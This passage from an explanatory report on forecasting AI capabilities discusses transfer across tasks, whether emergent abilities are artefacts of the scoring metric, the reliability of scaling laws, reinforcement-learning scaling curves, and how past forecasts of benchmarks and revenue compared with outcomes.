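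| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics problems with an answer key produced 45% of the improvement that chat training produced on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. So skill carried over from checkable tasks to one that is hard to check, but the benefit seems to have levelled off. Another model of the same size, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

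The last row fits verifier's law poorly. Chat training improved mathematics and code about as much as mathematics training did, without using any reference answers. The verifier helped mainly on the hardest competition problems, where it raised the score from 7.7 to 14.3, while chat training raised it to 11.7.

Before this training, the model had learned only to predict text, so part of its gain in chat probably came from learning to respond to a request at all. A commercial model can already do that, so it would have less to gain. Each run also took only about three hours on eight processors, so the results may be weak evidence about long runs, where an answer key could matter much more.

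Other studies find that transfer is unreliable. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 openly available models that were strong at mathematics and found that only some carried their gains over to other tasks. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports limited gains outside mathematics. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised the average puzzle score from about 9 to between 21 and 24 but made coding worse, whereas Yin's group saw coding improve by 24 points.

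*REASONING GYM* (2025) is more favourable and reports that models trained on games improved at algebra. But both are easy to check, so this result is little evidence about research judgement. Yin's experiment is more relevant. It suggests that practice on checkable tasks improves other skills up to a point, after which developers need a way to reward those skills directly.

### Other explanations for uneven progress

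Some skills may improve early because there is more training text for them, not because they are easy to check. Karpathy also counts the supply of text as a factor. If it determines the order in which skills appear, a skill that is hard to check but well documented should appear early. No verifier can grade a conversation, yet fluent conversation arrived with GPT-3.5, well before models could solve olympiad problems.

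The same explanation predicts that some easily checked skills will lag because people have written little about them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on other subjects did little to improve models at logic, simulation and questions about tables, which are less common in pretraining text. It improved them much more at mathematics, code and science. But models improved at the rarer tasks when they practised them directly, so the shortage of text seems to have limited transfer without preventing learning.

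Commercial demand is another of Karpathy's factors. If demand determines which skills improve fastest, we should expect companies to pay for graders wherever the work is valuable, even if it is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and which are also easy to check, so it could be due to either demand or ease of checking. Progress in competition mathematics fits ease of checking better, because few customers pay for olympiad solutions. But demand is a better fit for the rise in GDPval scores, because professional work is valuable even though an expert needs an hour to compare two pieces of it.

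Some weaknesses fit neither explanation well. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a summary of a talk by Peter Gostev of the model-comparison site Arena, reports that models still struggle to reject questions that rest on a false premise. Testers can quickly check whether a model notices a planted false premise, and customers presumably want models that do.

Task length is another possible cause. If it were the cause, a short task such as writing a polite refusal should be easy even if nobody can mark it objectively, and a project lasting months should be hard even with perfect tests. Recent software results count against the expectation about long projects. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt forecast in April 2026 that by the end of the year AI systems would succeed half the time on fairly difficult software tasks that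 take people years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy and cheap to check.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post attributes much of this success to how easily such projects can be divided and delegated. On that view, models should do worse on work that would be hard to hand to a huge team of people who each know little about the whole, such as a long proof that depends on one new idea. A proof checker can verify the finished proof in seconds, but nobody can split up the search for the idea. Ease of checking alone would predict slow progress on such proofs only where models almost never succeed by chance.

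Models also lack physical experience. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an opinion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists learning from video among the abilities language models do not yet have. If missing physical experience explains why some skills lag, AI should lag at loading a dishwasher, even though a camera could check the result in seconds. It should also lag on written questions about the physical world.

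Models have improved quickly on written questions about common sense. SimpleBench tests this with questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) reports that strong high-school students score about 75% and that o1 scored about half as much. It also reports that the best models reached roughly human level about a year and a half later. Karpathy had expected common sense to lag, too. But each SimpleBench question has a right answer, and companies can train on similar ones, so the scores don't show how a model would manage in a real kitchen.

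## Whether sudden jumps come from the scoring rule

Much of the evidence that skills emerge unpredictably comes from test scores that stay near zero across several model sizes and then jump. People who think small experiments can predict what larger models will do suspect that strict scoring causes many of these jumps. If a test gives no credit for nearly correct answers, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. A developer who had measured the improvement differently might have predicted the skill.

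### Ten tokens that all have to be right

Suppose the answers on a test are ten tokens long and a model earns a mark only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the mark with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of earning the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
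| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The average number of wrong tokens falls from five to three to one. The chance of earning the mark barely changes between the first two rows and then rises to 35%, although both columns describe the same models.

This is the idea behind Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). The three Stanford researchers start from the fact that a model's chance of getting a token right is e^(−loss). For an answer of L tokens this gives:

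score = e^(−L × loss)

The numbers being added fully determine the digits of their sum, so the loss on those digits has no minimum above zero and may fall towards zero as a power of model size. The formula then has the same form as Krajewski's law. The loss roughly halves between the first and second models in the table. If the second model is ten times the size of the first and the loss keeps falling at that rate, two further models, each ten times larger than the last, should score about 16% and 39%. Those scores would be hard to predict from the first two alone, which are 0.1% and 3%.

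Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. A model that gets every token right in half its answers and every token wrong in the rest also has a p of 0.5, but it earns the mark half the time rather than the one time in 1,000 that independent errors would give. The calculation therefore depends on errors being spread fairly evenly across answers.

### Marking the same answers differently

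Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers earned marks, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped, as earlier researchers had reported. The group then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each one. This distance fell smoothly as the models grew.

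They also generated more test questions and kept the strict marking. Every model then scored above chance, and accuracy rose smoothly. The size of the test matters because a model with a 0.1% chance of a right answer will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, but will get about ten right on 10,000 questions. The choice of models can also make a rise look abrupt. The largest GPT-3 has 26 times as many parameters as the next one down, so any improvement between those sizes appears as a single step.

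Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported many sudden skills. At most five of its 39 main metrics showed any. More than 92% of the reported cases came from two metrics, an exact match with the expected text and a multiple-choice grade that gives a mark if the model puts its highest probability on the right option. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so this concentration is stronger evidence that the scoring rule matters than it would be if most tasks used only those two metrics. With about ten families of models, there are close to 90,000 combinations of task, metric and family, and a few would show a jump by chance.

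The "at most five" figure depends on a formula that divides the total rise in a score by the typical step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 from this formula, far below the threshold of 100 for a jump. The 92% figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from cases that a person labelled by hand.

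Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps where nobody had reported any. Image-recognition networks improve gradually as they grow, but they appeared to learn to classify handwritten digits suddenly when the group gave credit only for getting a whole set right. Networks trained to reconstruct photographs also showed a jump when the group counted only reconstructions whose error fell below a cutoff.

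They claim only that some reported jumps are artefacts of the analysis, and they say that nothing in the paper rules out real ones. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went much further in its article on the work, which has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that on arithmetic a developer who counted wrong tokens would have seen improvement in models that scored as failures when only exact answers counted.

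### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether a better metric always removes the jump. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the school mathematics test GSM8K in both languages.

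Models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters all began to improve at about the same loss, so the threshold depends on loss, not on size itself. The value of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's figures. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that much smaller models of nearly all sizes, trained on a recall task, also acquired a skill at about the same loss.

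Du and colleagues then scored the two exams with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Under both measures, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about the same threshold.

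The Brier score did fall earlier, but that doesn't necessarily show hidden progress, because the score can fall without a model learning anything about the subject. On a four-option exam, a model that ignores the question and always answers A with complete confidence scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, an average of 1.5. If it still ignored the question but gave each option a probability of 0.25, it would halve its score to 0.75.

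This matters because Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 paper used the Brier score to remove jumps in the scores of LaMDA, a family of Google models. Du and colleagues calculate what blind guessing would score on the four tasks and conclude that only the largest LaMDA model beat it. Their conclusion depends on an inference about how the scores were normalized, but if they are right, the smooth curve mostly reflected models learning to guess sensibly.

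Part of the threshold on MMLU may come from Du's models learning the question format, since Bhagia and colleagues found that small models cannot handle questions that list the options and ask for a letter. But Du and colleagues note that scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the beginning, and they suspect the exams are simply harder. They tried continuous scores only on the two exams, so all-or-nothing scoring could still account for the threshold on school mathematics, where an answer takes several steps and the mark depends on the final number.

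*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also disputes the idea that metrics explain all sudden jumps. It reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time in small models. This is some evidence of a real reorganization in the models, though a change in word choice is very different from a commercially valuable or worrying skill.

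If Du and colleagues are right about thresholds, developers can predict when an ability will appear only if they already know its threshold. The scaling law then gives the compute at which a model will cross it. A developer whose models all have losses above the threshold sees only flat scores, which don't show where the threshold is. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models won't necessarily reveal new thresholds.

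### Partial credit and the whole answer

Another objection to the 2023 paper is that partial credit measures something users don't want. Someone who asks for a sum has no use for an answer with four digits right out of five. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues along these lines that the dispute is about what a score shows about mastery of the task, as well as the score's mathematical form. By that standard the jump in exact answers is real, because users went from having a model that couldn't do their sums to having one that could.

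This is right about usefulness, but the jump can still be predictable. If the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly and mistakes are roughly independent, a forecaster can use that number to calculate the whole-answer score, as in the ten-token example. The forecaster can then use partial credit to predict the result while still measuring it by exact marking. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly say that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting and that anyone who prefers strict ones needs a lot of test data.

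The method works best on tasks like arithmetic, where each answer has a known length and one correct form. It is much harder to count the things that must go right in a legal brief, or to define what makes a security exploit nine-tenths correct.

### Why wrong answers have to be forecast too

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though every question has a short list of options and developers can read the model's probability for each. Their paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, was presented in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tested five families of open models on 12 well-known benchmarks. For each question, they followed the model's output through the steps that turn it into a score, and measured at each step how closely the result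 still correlated with training compute.

The first quantity is the probability the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could have written. On ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions on which Bhagia's forecasts were worst, this probability tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides it by the total probability of all the listed options. The resulting share tracked compute that closely for only about 40% of the questions. Converting the shares into Brier scores changed little, and converting them into right-or-wrong marks weakened the link further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

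Performance becomes harder to predict mostly because of the probabilities models give to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The right answer has half of the total, so the model is marked correct. A larger model gives the right answer 0.04, but it has also learned a common misconception and gives that wrong answer 0.05. With the other two unchanged, the right answer's share falls to 40% and the model is marked wrong. Its Brier score also gets worse, from 0.34 to 0.62.

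To forecast the score, a developer therefore has to forecast the probability of each specific wrong answer as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found some regularity in how these probabilities change together as compute grows, and think it may be possible to find scaling laws for wrong answers. Nobody has made such a forecast yet.

The result also narrows the disagreement with Du's group. The 2023 paper had treated the Brier score as a way to restore smooth progress, but the later one finds that it does not restore predictability. Du and colleagues had made a similar point about studies that measure only the probability a model gives to the right option, since the probability of wrong options can rise at the same time. However, the 2024 correlations are for individual questions. The average over a thousand questions is easier to predict, because many of the irregular changes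 cancel out.

### How many tasks improve smoothly

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took results on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether the test scores on each task followed a straight line when plotted against the loss, transformed in a standard way. Scores on only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

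In their 2026 paper on small experiments, Lourie and a different group of colleagues later cited this result as "as little as 39%" of tasks scaling reliably. The original gives a single count from one collection of tasks, not the lowest of several estimates as that wording suggests, and the share could be higher or lower for another set. The 39% also depends on the kind of formula used. A score that rises sharply along an S-shaped curve counts as a failure here, although Ruan's and Krajewski's methods can sometimes forecast such a curve once it has begun to rise.

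Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre's study and another by Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. One difference was that Gadre's version had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's results showed no trend only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Gadre's results covered a wider range and did show a trend.

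The conclusion can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. The group compared models that Gadre's team had pretrained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

Lourie, Hu and Cho reused other people's models, and they describe downstream scaling laws as unreliable "under current practice". Better tuning revealed the scaling law for the loss in Lourie's later work, and it might do the same for some of the 28 tasks. For now, a developer can't assume that a test score will follow a smooth line just because the loss does.

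### Attempts to forecast a skill in advance

Two projects from 2026 look for signals that appear earlier than a test score. In the first, Patel and colleagues measure how well a model predicts an expert's solution. They calculate 80 statistics, such as how often the model's first guess matches the solution and how confident it is when it guesses wrong. The best single statistic predicted how models would rank only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.54 between its ranking and the real one on tests not used to select it. Combining three statistics raised the correlation to 0.78, close to the 0.81 from all 80.

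Patel and colleagues also used the method to choose training data, which is hard to do well using the loss. With models of 4 million to 90 million parameters, they ranked 25 text collections by how good a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each would be. The ranking was as good as one from testing the small models directly and took about a ten-thousandth of the compute. In a third experiment, they extrapolated from early in a training run to a point with 18 times as much compute. Their forecasts of accuracy had about half the error of other methods.

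The method requires a task that someone has already identified and good solutions to it. In the main experiment, three strong open models wrote the solutions, and Patel and colleagues kept the wrong ones too, which suggests that the solutions needn't be perfect. A developer gets no warning about a skill they don't think to test. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough, since the best of 18 models may still fail nearly every time.

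The second project, Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), forecasts when a skill will appear during a training run. The skill is induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if a document mentions "Marta Kovac" and later repeats "Marta", a model with this skill will predict "Kovac" next. Earlier research had found that models develop induction in two stages. They first form a component that attends to the previous token, then a second component that uses the first to find the earlier occurrence.

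Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only their random starting values. The order in which the runs formed the first component almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The component formed a median of 975 training steps before the skill appeared, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the skill as it arrived.

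The runs acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A guess of 6,500 for every run, near the middle of that range, would never have been wrong by more than 900 steps. Howe's forecasts were intervals about 300 steps wide, which is an improvement, though the timing was not very uncertain to begin with.

He then applied the rule, unchanged, to new runs. It was right for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten in a different artificial language. But adding 975 steps failed when he halved the learning rate or the batch size, because either change more than doubled the gap between the component forming and the skill arriving. A proportional rule, that the skill arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the component forms, also fitted these runs. It then gave correct forecasts for all five runs at another learning rate.

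The most instructive result is a case where the alarm failed. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction, then trained ten models in a way that prevented them from learning induction. The alarm went off in all ten. A stricter alarm, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false warnings on these runs. Howe could discover the problem only because he had deliberately trained models that couldn't acquire the skill, and a company with one enormous training run has no such models for comparison.

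Howe lists use on frontier models as "not established". He studied one skill, whose precursor researchers already knew, in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Nobody knows the precursors of most skills that worry people, such as finding security holes. He did find the same order of events in public models from three families, with up to about a billion parameters. In one of them, the first component had formed after 1 billion tokens, while the skill was still absent. Even so, this kind of warning arrives after training has begun, so it could help a company decide when to stop and test a model, but not whether to start training it.

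### The level at which a skill becomes useful

Even if a developer extends a smooth curve correctly, someone still has to decide which point on it matters, and that depends on who uses the model and whether they can check its work.

Two people can agree on every point of the curve and still disagree about when a skill arrived, because they need different levels of reliability. In the example of the ten tokens, the model with a p of 0.7 gives a fully correct answer only 3% of the time. A programmer with a reliable test suite can let it try 100 times and has about a 94% chance of getting at least one answer that works. A nurse who asks for a drug dose gets one answer and can't easily tell whether it is right. Even the model with a p of 0.99 would be dangerous for her, because it gives a wrong answer one time in ten. If the loss per token falls at the rate assumed earlier, reaching a p of 0.99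 takes a model more than 200,000 times larger than reaching 0.7.

Like the programmer, a hacker with a copy of the target can test attacks before using one, so a score that looks negligible on a benchmark may already matter for security. Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2023 that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and that they knew of no study of whether people judge a model's work by a threshold. Such studies would help forecasters at least as much as a smoother score would. OpenAI expects its loss to reach about 0.69 soon, and that forecast could prove accurate to the second decimal place. To forecast skills from it, someone would also have to work out how low the loss must go before a model can do a particular job well enough to be used for it.

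## How forecasts of capability have turned out beyond pretraining

The loss measures progress in pretraining, but much of the improvement since GPT-4 came from reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. To forecast these gains, developers can run small training experiments, as they do for pretraining, or extend the trend in past models' scores without considering how the models learn.

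### A curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study of how scores rise with RL compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). They tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts a model gets right. It can't exceed 100%, so they chose a curve that levels off:

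R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A model that starts at 21%, with a ceiling of 61%, a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, would reach 41% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 48% after 8,000, 53% after 16,000 and 59% after 64,000. Over this range, each doubling of compute adds less than the one before.

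Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and held back 1,000 to test it. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the irregular early stretch, and it closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

These RL forecasts reached 2 and 2.8 times beyond the data, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss reached at least 10,000 times beyond. The RL forecasts also used the early part of the run they predicted, so they are less useful to a company deciding whether to start one. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, a larger increase than anyone has tested the curve on. They leave a law that covers model size and data to future work.

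The curve is more useful for choosing between recipes. Storing the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Small batches looked better early on, but large ones overtook them, and the fits can show such a crossing before it happens. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 2 points either way, so smaller differences between recipes mean little. The fits worked best for stable recipes. Some of the alternatives broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve can't predict.

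### When the test is on another subject

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried the method on other subjects. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

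They compared Khatri's curve with a simpler law that Meta has used, in which the score rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. The two were often almost identical within the fitted range but diverged beyond it. In the example above, the simpler law, fitted to the scores at 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, would predict 68% at 64,000, well above the ceiling. The first 200 steps were not enough to tell which law would forecast better. The mathematics-only model followed the simpler law more closely, while the model that also practised coding levelled off, as Khatri's curve predicts.

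Forecasts for mathematics tests were reliable under both kinds of training, but those for coding and planning were less so. The average over all the tests was steadier than any single test. It was also hard to predict which other skills would improve, since the same mathematics training moved the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL mostly changes how often a model chooses each method it already knows. Suppose a model tries method X on 60% of attempts, Y on 30% and Z on 10%, and the training problems favour X and Z equally. In the limiting case of their theory, training removes Y and leaves the others in their old proportion, so X rises to 86% and Z to 14%. The model gets slightly better at new problems that only Z can solve, but can no longer solve those that need Y. In Qwen's solutions to 240 questions,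 the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, so some methods may be new, or may have been too rare to show up before.

A forecast of a model's score on a single attempt doesn't show whether training will raise or lower the share of problems it can solve in many attempts. That share matters to an attacker who can try a thousand times. On several mathematics tests, the trained model was right more often than the original on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024 attempts at each. On a task called BoxNet, which the original rarely solved, both scores rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

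Other researchers are working on the missing parts of the law. Cheng and colleagues cite 2026 studies that relate RL gains to model size, data and the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits laws for the best settings, model size and data size at a given amount of compute, and checks small experiments against large ones. It still describes RL scaling as poorly understood, from game-playing agents to language models.

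### Extending the record of past models

People outside the companies can't run these experiments on leading models and often don't know how much compute went into them, but they do know when each model came out and how it scored. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research and the MATS training programme, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of forecasting from these release dates and scores.

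Each method starts from either a model's pretraining compute or its release date. Some methods predict a benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. Others use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score. The measure is either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks, much like Ruan's first quantity.

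To test the methods, they sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period on six benchmarks:

| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
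| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicts capability well, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. But few leading models were available to test on, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be.

Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their real forecasts, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. They forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, and Cybench uses security challenges from professional competitions. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert gets 1.

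The software around a model mattered more than the forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the group's simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. The group therefore made separate forecasts for simple and optimised setups, except on RE-Bench, where it had no results from optimised setups.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, together with the median forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey about a year earlier. Apollo's forecasts were for January 2026, so the two can be set side by side:

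| Benchmark | Apollo, simple setup | Apollo, optimised setup | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

A curve fitted to past models and the median guess of 421 people gave almost the same forecasts on the first two benchmarks, and both were too high on software and too low on security. The low RE-Bench forecast is less of a failure than it looks, because it assumed little effort to get the best out of the models and the result covers only five of the seven tasks. Still, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the expert around December 2026, and models did so about a year earlier. That was within their 95% interval, but the interval was very wide, from August 2025 to May 2033.

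They also expected an optimised agent to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, but the benchmark stopped being a good test of the forecast. Epoch AI's writer had doubted that faulty questions were holding scores down, because the error rate was estimated at 5 to 10%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score above 90% might reflect memorisation as much as skill.

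The group's main worry was that reasoning models like o1 could bring faster progress than it forecast, because it had fitted nearly all its curves to models whose gains came from pretraining. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench are consistent with this, but the result on SWE-bench Verified is not.

### Trends in a single number

Two organisations publish measures meant to summarise a model's general ability. METR's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

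In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Someone extending the trend for a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have forecast 3.6 hours at the slower rate and 17 hours at the faster one. The actual figure was 12 hours, closer to the faster forecast. The horizon kept growing exponentially, but a forecaster who didn't know that the rate had changed would have underestimated it by a factor of more than three. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

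The measure has since reached its limit. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours" and considers estimates above that unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the results can't show how long a task would have to be for the model to fail half the time. Forecasts of longer horizons therefore can't be scored until METR has longer tasks. Critics also say that horizons overstate what models can do in real work.

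Epoch's Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet. The best score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch calculated from data up to December 2025 that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The acceleration came while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nobody could have inferred it from the loss.

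At 15 points a year, the index would have risen from GPT-5's 150 to about 166 by September 2026, one point below the actual score. The older rate of about 8 points a year would have taken it only to 159. The closer forecast relies partly on hindsight, because Epoch estimated the faster rate partly from models released after GPT-5.

### What people forecast

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI timelines, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set up to collect forecasts about AI from experts, the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions.

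| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
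| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress in both mathematics and programming than most of the panel. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in the scenario.

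FRI likewise says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Yet in its survey of April and May 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's definition requires AI to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a person could hold these dates and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly.

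Todd's scoring has a bias that he doesn't discuss. Many of the forecasts are for the end of 2026, and he was writing in October. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as the real figure passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline, so the early results will contain a larger share of underestimates than the final ones. For example, his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high, but it was still open. The bias can't explain misses as large as the one on LiveCodeBench Pro, where the score was already more than double his forecast a year ahead of time.

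The Epoch AI survey avoids the problem because all its questions closed at the end of 2025, and its forecasters look much better. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld (a test of computer use) and 20 points too low on Cybench. But most were fairly junior people recruited through an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They may have been better forecasters than LEAP's panel, or just more optimistic in a year when optimists did well. Even they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

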